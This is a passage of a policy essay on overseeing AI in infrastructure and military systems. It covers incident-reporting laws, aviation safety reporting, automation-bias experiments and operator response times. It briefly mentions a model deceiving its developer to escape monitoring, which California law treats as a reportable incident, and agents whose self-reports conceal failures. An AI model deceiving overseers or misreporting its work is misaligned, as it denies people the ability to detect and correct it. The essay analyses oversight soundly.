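The log should hold each sensor reading and each command to the pumps, so that engineers can tell whether the AI misread the pressure or responded badly to a correct reading. A utility can easily detect a burst main, but finding the pattern behind it may take data from many cities. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the maker of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, including data from the utilities that run it. A maker with forty customers could notice that the controller overshoots whenever demand drops suddenly after midnight, which a single utility might dismiss as a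 fluke. Where relevant, the maker must also study how the controller interacts with other AI, such as a program that keeps rescheduling the same pumps to save electricity. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the maker to report a serious incident within 15 days of when the maker, or in some cases the utility, becomes aware of it. Reports go to the authority that supervises AI products in the country where the incident happened. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A maker that establishes a likely link between its AI and the incident before the deadline must report immediately. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

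The Act's definition of a serious incident, which the European Commission (2025) repeats in its draft guidance, also covers serious harm to health, property or the environment and breaches of fundamental rights. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft treats an infrastructure disruption as serious if it creates an imminent threat. The disruption must also be irreversible, so a three-hour blackout that ends when staff reclose the breakers might not qualify unless it caused one of the other harms. Nobody has to report a near miss, such as when an operator notices rising pressure and stops the pumps in time.

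The two-day deadline may rarely apply to the utilities it seems to be written for. If a maker already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The law firm Latham & Watkins says the draft guidance extends this exception to infrastructure under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, whose own rules would cover all other incidents. That saves companies from reporting the same event twice, and NIS2 requires a first warning within 24 hours. But the report would go to a cybersecurity authority, which would have to pass it on before anyone could take a faulty controller off the market.

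The maker must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the AI in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause until it has told the authorities. Otherwise, it could replace the faulty version with a patched one, leaving nobody able to reproduce the fault. The authority must notify the Commission of the incident immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days of the report. Under EU product law, these can include a recall. Fines for breaching a maker's main duties can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

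The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, but they apply only to high-risk AI, and it did delay the rules that define which AI is high-risk. In practice, the cycle therefore probably starts in December 2027 too.

### Who must report in the United States

California and New York require reports from the developers of the largest AI models, while a long-delayed federal rule would require reports from the companies that run infrastructure.

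The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Legislators justified it partly by saying that incident reports "enable monitoring of the post-deployment impacts of artificial intelligence". Large developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The law sets no safety standard for the models. Legislators also expected it to become outdated, so from 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's main definitions.

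Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

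The last kind requires no actual harm, so it is the closest the law comes to a near-miss report. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Smaller developers must report too, but the state can seek penalties only from those with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum is $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shortens the ordinary deadline to 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service,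 lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York exempts academic institutions and covers only models with some connection to the state.

A regulator would learn little about the burst water main under either law. The utility has no duty to report, even if its controller runs on one of these models, and the model's developer might have none either. Both states define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a short list of causes. These include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or crimes unsupervised, or evading control. A model that misreads a pressure sensor does none of these, so the developer would probably have to report only if the state treated the error as a loss of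 control.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, does cover the companies that run the plants. The proposed rule would affect an estimated 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure*. They would have 72 hours to report a qualifying cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026) describe in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* how a government shutdown then delayed CISA's public meetings until June.

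The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, found it still pending on 10 November, when only federal civilian agencies had to report to CISA. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, notes that the text is not public and that nobody outside government knows how much CISA has changed it. The reporting rule has already taken more than four years, a delay like the one that supporters of monitoring complain about in fixed safety rules.

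| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Maker of high-risk AI | Serious incidents | 2, 10 or 15 days | In practice from December 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Developer of a very large model | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer of a very large model | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | From January 2027 |
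| CIRCIA | Infrastructure company | Cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours, or 24 hours for ransoms | Final rule pending in November 2026 |

CIRCIA would still leave a gap, because it concerns unauthorised interference with computer systems. An incident in which an AI burst a main through its own error would probably not count. The reporting form that CISA introduced on 9 November has the same focus. According to Mascellino, it includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider threat. Some other federal rules cover accidents. For instance, electric utilities must report large outages to the Department of Energy whatever the cause. But such reports are scattered, and Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a single cyber incident at a utility can already require reports to several agencies, each with its own deadline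 and definitions.

### What makes aviation reporting work

On 1 December 1974, the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

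The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the space agency NASA responded in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes and close calls to NASA, whose analysts remove the names, look for patterns and alert people who can fix the problem. The system has received more than two million reports.

People send safety reports to NASA because they have little to fear. The FAA generally won't fine pilots or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation that they reported to NASA within ten days, provided that it caused no accident. NASA itself has no power to punish anyone. The FAA can also order every airline to repair a part or stop flying a model. According to the FAA, a joint programme with airlines and manufacturers that drew on many kinds of safety data cut the risk of death on American commercial flights by 83 per cent between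 1998 and 2008. Better aircraft and training also contributed, so the figure does not measure the effect of reporting alone.

Reports prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found 15,214 cases in just over three years in which helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and less than 400 feet vertically. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the data and the authority to move the helicopter route, but moved it only after the crash.

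The new AI laws copy little of this system. Article 73 requires reports only after harm, and they go to an authority that can order the product off the market, so makers have reason to read the definition of a reportable incident narrowly. California protects employees who handle catastrophic risks at AI developers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. None of these laws gives a control-room operator the protection a pilot gets for admitting that they watched an automated system go wrong and did not step in. Companies that report voluntarily to CISA can have their information shielded from public disclosure, but this mainly protects the company. Armed forces would find such an open system even harder to run because they keep many of their incidents secret.

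Aviation also gives little support to anyone who wants fewer rules before deployment, because regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers and license its crew. Reporting then reveals the faults that remain.

### Where monitoring can do most of the work

Monitoring teaches fastest when a system does the same small thing many times. If an AI fails with probability *p* on each use, and each use is independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the number of faultless uses needed to be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below *p*:

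$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To show that an AI fails less than once in a thousand uses, a company needs about 3,000 uses without a failure. A customer-service chatbot might have that many conversations in a day, but an AI that cuts off a city district ten times a year would take 300 years to reach 3,000 uses. The company may also have to start counting again after a major software update.

Customer service is also well suited to monitoring because customers notice many of the errors and complain, and because the company can usually repay what they lost, as Air Canada did after its chatbot gave a customer bad advice. A company can sample conversations each week, correct the wrong answers and compensate the people who relied on them. It should still send some customers, such as a caller who smells gas, straight to a person.

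Maintenance forecasts are another good candidate. Suppose a program predicts each week which of a utility's 600 pumps will soon need repair. Engineers can compare the forecasts with what they find when they open the pumps, and a false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit. A missed fault does little harm as long as the utility keeps its ordinary inspections and a spare pump. If managers cancel the inspections because the forecasts have been good, the program creates a risk that nobody assessed when it only gave advice.

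The main objection to monitoring after deployment is that some systems can cause a disaster the first time they fail, and investigating afterwards does not undo it. Supporters can reply that companies need not deploy everywhere at once. A utility could let an AI control pressure in one district of 2,000 homes, study every near miss for a year, and expand only if the record is good. This is sensible and would probably catch more faults than a long application form. But it relies on an autonomy limit, because someone has to fix in advance how much the AI may control. A small trial also cannot reveal faults that appear only at scale, such as thousands of controllers on one power grid responding to the same price signal in the same second.

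## Whether human supervisors catch the machine's errors

A person who must approve a machine's actions, or can stop them, protects the public only by noticing when the machine is wrong. Several critics doubt that people notice errors reliably enough for a law to depend on it. They still want machines to be supervised, but they object that lawmakers add a person to a risky system and then treat the risk as dealt with.

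### Why critics call the required approver a weak safeguard

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) compares 41 policy documents, more than half of them passed or proposed laws, with research on how people behave when a computer advises them. Some of the policies forbid fully automated decisions, some require that an official be able to overrule the machine, and others require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged three times as many correct as actually were. American judges often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which increased detention and, in some places, widened racial gaps.

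Green concludes that requiring human oversight can do harm, because it gives officials an excuse to adopt algorithms they would otherwise have to defend on their merits. A supplier can advertise an algorithm as more accurate than the staff, then blame the staff for missing its mistakes. Green wants agencies to improve or stop using any algorithm they would not trust without a supervisor.

Much of this evidence comes from courts, police forces and welfare offices, where the right answer is often disputed or never discovered. A waterworks operator, by contrast, can check a pressure gauge. Green also accepts that software should make most decisions where it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, which fits routine pressure control fairly well. For infrastructure, the argument is most useful as a warning against relying on human approval instead of thoroughly testing the machine.

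Human review can reduce a system's errors even when it misses many of them. Michigan used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that an audit found 93 per cent of the fully automated accusations to be wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap is not an exact measure of the effect of review. Reviewers probably spared many people a false accusation, but a system with a 44 per cent error rate still should not be used to accuse people.

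The supervisor can also be blamed for a failure that they had little power to prevent. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the people who designed it.

Elish's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the operators relied on a reading that wrongly suggested there was plenty. They switched off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Early news reports blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but the plant's designers had given them misleading instruments,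 and its managers had put up with a recurring fault in the pipes for weeks. The accident also shows that the power to override a machine can be dangerous, since the pumps would have helped if the operators had left them running.

Sometimes the company operating the system deserves part of the blame. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking when the computer was driving, and had done little to check that its drivers stayed alert. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that British and EU law should recognise that such failures are often outside the supervisor's control, and assign responsibility accordingly.

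Crootof and colleagues think many of these failures begin when lawmakers don't decide what the person is for. Lawmakers list what people do better and what machines do better, then assume that a combination will have the strengths of both. It can just as easily combine human slowness with a machine's inflexibility. The three legal scholars identify nine jobs that a law might give the person:

- correct the machine's errors, including bias and bad fits with a particular case;
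- take over or shut the system down in an emergency;
- give reasons for a decision;
- protect the dignity of the people it affects;
- bear responsibility;
- stand as a token that someone has done something about the risk;
- slow the system down;
- keep a human job in existence;
- help other people use the system.

The powers a human supervisor needs depend on the job. A supervisor who corrects errors must be able to change the result, one who explains a decision needs to understand it but may not need to change it, and one whose only job is to take the blame needs no powers.

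Human Rights Watch wants a person to decide on each killing, partly out of respect for the victim. An experiment showing that human approvers miss errors would refute any government claim that they protect against mistaken strikes, but it would not refute the argument from respect. Dignity is hardly an issue for a pump controller or a gun that shoots at missiles, so the case for an approver there depends mostly on how many errors that person catches.

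### What the experiments measured

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the largest experiments on a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly made some of the advice wrong.

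Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. A moderate background seems to make people more deferential than a minimal one. But these figures include changes from wrong to right, so they do not measure how often people accepted wrong advice. Participants also got only 53 per cent of the practice pictures right, when guessing would have scored about 50, so they had good reason to take advice.

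Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the AI's advice for themselves, an estimated 8.3 per cent of cadets switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong, against 18.2 per cent of the comparison group. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

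The researchers suggest that military training helped, but their study cannot establish this. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent, although the difference in bias remained after the researchers adjusted for these scores. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. In about 45 per cent of trials in both groups, the AI was right and the participant did not switch to its answer. Some of those participants may have distrusted the AI, while others may have been confident in their own judgment.

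The cadets' result is not a 92 per cent success rate at catching errors, because a participant who had independently made the same mistake as the AI kept the wrong answer and did not count as biased. Participants also answered before they saw the advice, whereas an approver in a control room normally sees the machine's proposal first. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people agree with an AI more readily when they see its answer before forming their own. The experiment also did not test whether people miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm, which is how someone supervising an automatic system is most likely to fail.

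Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding a person tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better.

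Those experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and the AI they tested is now outdated. If the pattern still holds, stronger AI will increase the number of tasks in which a human reviewer lowers average performance. That is a serious problem for approval rules, but it is not enough to reject them, because most of the experiments measured average accuracy, while a safety rule aims to prevent rare disasters. A reviewer could lower average accuracy by wrongly rejecting a dozen harmless pump adjustments and still serve the rule's purpose by stopping one command that would flood a hospital.

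### People who supervise AI agents

The supervisor of an AI agent must check far more than a friend-or-foe label. Mitchell and colleagues describe users who have to follow the agent's plan, the tools it picks and the information it passes between them, all while it repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Many develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve. An agent's report on its own work can also conceal a failure, so even a supervisor who reads it carefully may miss the problem. The paper is an argument based on other people's research, and there are still few experiments on supervising agents.

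*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study by Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, had 248 people use language-model agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making card payments. The agents could work well if their plan was good and the user stepped in where necessary while they carried it out. But users easily trusted plans that were plausible but wrong.

Professionals take similar shortcuts. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how customers used the company's coding agent. New users let it act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about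 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users.

Those users had chosen to switch from approving the agent's actions to supervising them. That may be a sensible use of their attention, but the figures don't show whether they interrupted the agent at the right moments. Programmers can also usually undo a bad edit, but an operator can't undo a burst water main.

Newer models, which make fewer mistakes on many tasks, have already replaced the ones in these studies. Fewer mistakes reduce harm, but they also give supervisors less practice at catching them. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

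### The Patriot shootdowns and the school in Minab

The crew that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003 trusted a machine's wrong classification, but they also had little other information. The British inquiry found that their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had to contact headquarters by a radio relay through another battery. Ten days later, on 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White.

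According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, an officer responded to a false missile track by ordering the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, without a separate order to shoot. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents, which killed three people in all, as a mixture of human and machine failures, made more likely by the army's established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

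In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In the Iraq war, however, Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for each missile. If the software had misidentified one sortie in 4,500 as a missile, about half of its alarms would have been false. Crews would then have had good reason to look for other evidence before firing, but their training for a massed attack would have led them to expect nearly every alarm to be real.

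Distrusting a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The advice to be more sceptical that would have suited operators in Kuwait would have been wrong aboard the Vincennes. Operators in both cases needed a way to tell which outputs to doubt.

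A much larger case is unresolved. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps staff identify targets. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in one army corps had used Maven to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Maven helped American forces strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

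US officials have told journalists that the causes of the strike included outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported these accounts in late November, when the Pentagon had still not published its findings. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters that a person makes the final decision, and that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike.

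The public record establishes the strike, the deaths and the use of Maven in the campaign, but not whether the software proposed the school as a target, what the person who approved the strike saw, or how much time that person had to review it.

The officials' explanations also call for different remedies. If an old database listed the building as military, staff working without AI could have made the same mistake, and checking Maven's proposal against that database would not have revealed it. The remedy would be newer imagery and a source independent of the database. If people relied too much on AI, they skipped a check they would otherwise have made, and the remedy would be more time or more staff. Until the Pentagon publishes what happened, Minab is a reason to investigate how people approve targets at this pace, but it is not yet evidence of automation bias.

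### Four hundred recommendations and eight mistakes

Some simple arithmetic shows how much protection an approver might provide. Suppose an AI recommends 400 changes to a water network during an eight-hour shift, 2 per cent of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches 40 per cent of the errors. The number of wrong recommendations that get through is

$$400 \times 0.02 \times (1 - 0.40) = 4.8$$

The AI makes eight mistakes, of which the reviewer stops about three and about five reach the pumps. Stopping three is worthwhile if any of them was dangerous, but a company that told the public a human checks every action would give a misleading impression of safety.

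The reviewer has 72 seconds for each recommendation. If the company doubles the workload, that falls to 36 seconds, and the reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of the machine's errors. The table shows what happens if the share falls to 20 per cent, along with some changes that might help. All the figures are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Wrong recommendations | What the reviewer catches | Wrong ones that get through |
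|---|---|---|---|
| 400 recommendations | 8 | 40% | 4.8 |
| 800 recommendations | 16 | 20% | 12.8 |
| 400, with regular test errors | 8 | 70% | 2.4 |
| 400, from an AI that errs half as often | 4 | 40% | 2.4 |
| 400, but the reviewer sees only the riskiest 40 | 8, of which 6 are among the 40 | 80% of the 6 | 3.2 |

Doubling the workload nearly triples the number of missed errors, because the AI makes more of them and the reviewer has less time to find each one. Halving the AI's error rate reduces missed errors as much as raising the reviewer's catch rate from 40 to 70 per cent, which supports Green's advice to fix the algorithm first. Reviewing only the 40 riskiest recommendations lets through fewer errors than reviewing all 400, because the reviewer has twelve minutes for each, but this works only if the company can tell which recommendations are risky.

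The table leaves out the harm from wrong refusals. If the reviewer also rejects 5 per cent of the 392 correct recommendations, about 20 good changes do not happen. Most of those refusals might waste a little electricity in a water network, but in an air-defence battery each might let a missile hit its target.

**Test errors** are mistakes that a company deliberately mixes in with the real recommendations to see whether the reviewer notices. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. The method can improve attention as well as measure it, because people often overlook things they rarely see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. That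 experiment involved no AI, and the 70 per cent in the table is only a guess at how far test errors might help a control-room reviewer.

A few test errors give only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches mistakes. If a reviewer catches 5 out of 12 in one shift, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 15 to 72 per cent. If the same reviewer catches 100 out of 240 over twenty shifts, the range narrows to about 35 to 48 per cent. The company must also make sure that a test command can never reach the equipment, even if the reviewer approves it. The test errors should be as hard to spot as real ones, since a reviewer tested only on absurd commands may score much higher than they would on real errors.

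### When oversight can work

Defenders of human oversight can accept most of this evidence and still argue that many of the people who failed had been given little chance of succeeding. They would say that supervisors need good information, enough time, the authority to act, proper training and no penalty for refusing. The evidence supports each of these conditions but also shows that some are hard to meet.

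Supervisors need information from a source other than the machine. The operators at Three Mile Island needed a direct reading of the water level, and the first Patriot crew needed better contact with other units. A longer explanation from the AI is a poor substitute. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust an AI's recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. The EU's Article 14 calls for supervisors to be able to interpret a system's output, but a second pressure sensor may do more for safety than an explanation of why the AI recommends opening a valve.

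The time a supervisor has to check each decision depends on how many there are and how soon each is due. Some machines act too fast for any person to respond, however many supervisors a company hires. With slower machines, a company can limit the number of approvals per shift. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating supervisors before their attention fades and adding deliberate pauses at important decisions. Green notes that asking people for their own answer before showing them the machine's can also help. These measures cost money and slow the system down, so companies have a reason to drop them once it has worked well for a year.

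Authority to stop the machine is of little use without training, which should include practice at stopping it. Green reports that training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Training also cannot cover a system that its makers have hidden. Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system pushed their noses down. Boeing initially blamed the pilots, but Crootof and colleagues describe how the company had misled regulators about the system, so that the training materials said too little about it.

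The last condition, that operators can refuse a recommendation without being punished, is the easiest to overlook. Refusing a correct recommendation causes a visible delay, while an operator who approves a wrong one can say that everyone relied on the machine. If managers count refusals against staff, approving is the safest choice for an operator's career. After a disaster, the operator may still take the blame, as Elish warns. A company that wants honest refusals therefore has to protect people who refuse in good faith, even when they turn out to be wrong.

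How much a supervisor must do also varies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Each is more demanding than the one before. An operator who takes over the pumps when an alarm sounds needs practice at running them by hand, but doesn't have to judge every decision the AI makes. A law that requires only a reliable takeover may therefore improve safety more than one that requires a person to find eight errors in 400.

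### What a regulator should ask to see

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a job description or a training certificate is not enough. Green would forbid a government agency to use an algorithm for important decisions until it had published evidence that its proposed form of oversight works and the public had been able to review and approve the plan. A regulator could adapt the first part of that idea for a utility, and ask for the following before it counts an approver as a safeguard:

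- a statement of which errors the person is supposed to catch, and what they can do about them;
- a trial that compares the AI alone, the staff alone and the two together, with errors as rare as they will be in service;
- the share of test errors that ordinary staff catch, including on the night shift, and the share of correct recommendations they refuse;
- the largest number of decisions that one person will handle in an hour;
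- a list of the information the person can check that does not come from the AI;
- records of past refusals and of how managers treated the people who made them.

The trial has to be large enough to support the claim. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its staff miss fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous commands, a utility would need them to catch about 60 test commands in a row. A simulator can produce that many in a few weeks, even if the real network would see only one dangerous command in ten years. The utility should repeat the trial after a major software update or a cut in staff, because either could change the result.

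Officials who review American weapons under Directive 3000.09 could ask for much the same figures from test ranges, though they might have to keep them secret. Stress is harder to reproduce than workload, and no simulator fully recreates what a crew feels when they believe a missile is about to kill them. Good trial results are therefore weaker evidence that a missile battery crew will catch errors in combat than that waterworks operators will catch them at work.

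In either case, if staff and AI together let through as many dangerous errors as the AI alone, the regulator should not count human supervision as a safeguard. It should require the operator to use a better AI or set tighter limits on what the AI can do.

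## Whether there is time for a person to decide

Even a well-trained operator with good instruments cannot prevent harm that occurs before they can act. Nuclear regulators, who have dealt with this problem for decades, compare the time before harm occurs with the time a person needs to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it. This method also works for other machines.

### How to compare the times

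The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes this comparison when a power company wants to rely on its operators in case a reactor's protection software fails. The guidance in NRC's *DI&C-ISG-05* (2008) counts the time for diagnosis as well as the time for pressing buttons. It also adds a margin, which can equal the longest time operators would need to recover from any one plausible mistake. Written out step by step, the test is

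$$T_{\text{available}} > T_{\text{notice}} + T_{\text{understand}} + T_{\text{decide}} + T_{\text{act}} + T_{\text{margin}}$$

Suppose a faulty AI is overfilling a chemical tank at a waterworks, and the tank will overflow in five minutes. The operator needs 30 seconds to notice, two minutes to find the cause, 15 seconds to decide and 45 seconds to close the valve. That takes three and a half minutes, which leaves a minute and a half to spare. If the operator closes the wrong valve first and takes two minutes to correct the mistake, the total is five and a half minutes and the tank overflows. The waterworks should therefore fit an automatic cut-off.

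Drills can make operators look faster than they would be in an emergency. A 2007 NRC report on manual actions during fires warns that a timed demonstration leaves out smoke, noise, stress and differences between crews. Published response times can also become outdated. An American standard, listed in the GlobalSpec catalogue, helps designers decide whether a safety action can be left to an operator or must be automated. The NRC cautioned that the standard's time intervals came from analogue controls and might not suit digital ones.

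The time available also depends on the kind of rule. Under an override rule, the machine has already acted, so a person has only until its mistake causes damage. Under an approval rule, a person has as long as the action can safely wait. An approval rule can therefore suit even a very fast action, provided it isn't urgent. For example, a breaker opens in a fraction of a second, so nobody could override a mistaken command to open one for maintenance. But the maintenance can usually wait until the afternoon, which gives an operator time to approve the command first.

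When an action is urgent, an approval rule can fail because the answer comes too late, which has the same effect as switching the machine off, or because the operator approves everything on sight to keep up. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, calls the second outcome the worst of both options, because the review slows the system without making it safer. It recommends slowing or narrowing the system until a person can properly review its actions, or admitting that the machine decides and designing the controls accordingly.

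### Power grids and reactors

When a tree touches a high-voltage line, a protective relay detects the short circuit and signals a breaker to disconnect the line. *Redundancy of Protection System Elements* (2009), a technical paper from NERC, the body that sets North American grid reliability standards, gives an example where this takes four cycles of alternating current, or about 67 milliseconds. If the breaker sticks in that example, other breakers have 12 cycles, or a fifth of a second, to disconnect the fault. A person needs about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, and would need more time to work out which line is at fault.

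Automatic load shedding is almost as fast. When a grid suddenly loses a large power station, its frequency drops, and relays cut off blocks of customers before more generators disconnect to avoid damage. The EU's 2016 network code on demand connection requires this equipment to be able to act within 150 milliseconds after the frequency reaches a set level. Operators can still protect a hospital, but only by leaving its district off the list of blocks to be cut off beforehand.

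A reactor's protection system shuts it down by releasing control rods that stop the chain reaction. NRC's *Westinghouse STS*, a set of model operating rules for a common type of American reactor, allows a rod at most 2.2 seconds to drop, although the limit can vary between plants. Staff test the rods before restarting a reactor they have opened. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advises safety analysts to show that automatic safety systems can protect the reactor by themselves at first. It also advises them to assume that operators do nothing useful for a set period, such as 30 minutes for actions in the control room or 60 minutes elsewhere in the plant.

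The 30 minutes is a deliberately cautious assumption, and operators can often act much sooner. On 22 February 1983, the automatic shutdown failed at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, and operators shut the reactor down by hand. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough*, staff did not realise that the protection system had failed, and they restarted the reactor. Three days later the system failed again, and the operators shut the reactor down within about half a minute. They were a valuable backup to a system that could shut the reactor down without waiting for them.

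Relays and reactor protection systems use no AI, and mostly compare a measurement with a fixed threshold. Their record supports letting a narrow, well-tested device act without approval, but it is much weaker evidence for letting an AI that chooses among many actions do so.

Restoring power after a blackout allows far more time. In the Iberian blackout of April 2025, the grid collapsed about half a minute after the first large loss of generation, but Spain's transmission network was not fully back until about four the next morning, more than fifteen hours later. If an AI had proposed 200 switching steps and an operator had spent 30 seconds checking each one, the checks would have added at most 100 minutes, and less if operators had reviewed later steps while crews completed earlier ones. A longer blackout harms people without power, but reconnecting too many customers at once can cause a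 second collapse, so approval is probably worth the delay.

### Ships, bases and Ukraine's interceptor drones

For air defence, the time available depends mainly on how far away the defenders detect a threat and how fast it moves. A radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth blocks the line of sight. The table uses round figures for speed and gives times until impact, so the defenders have less time than it shows to launch an interceptor.

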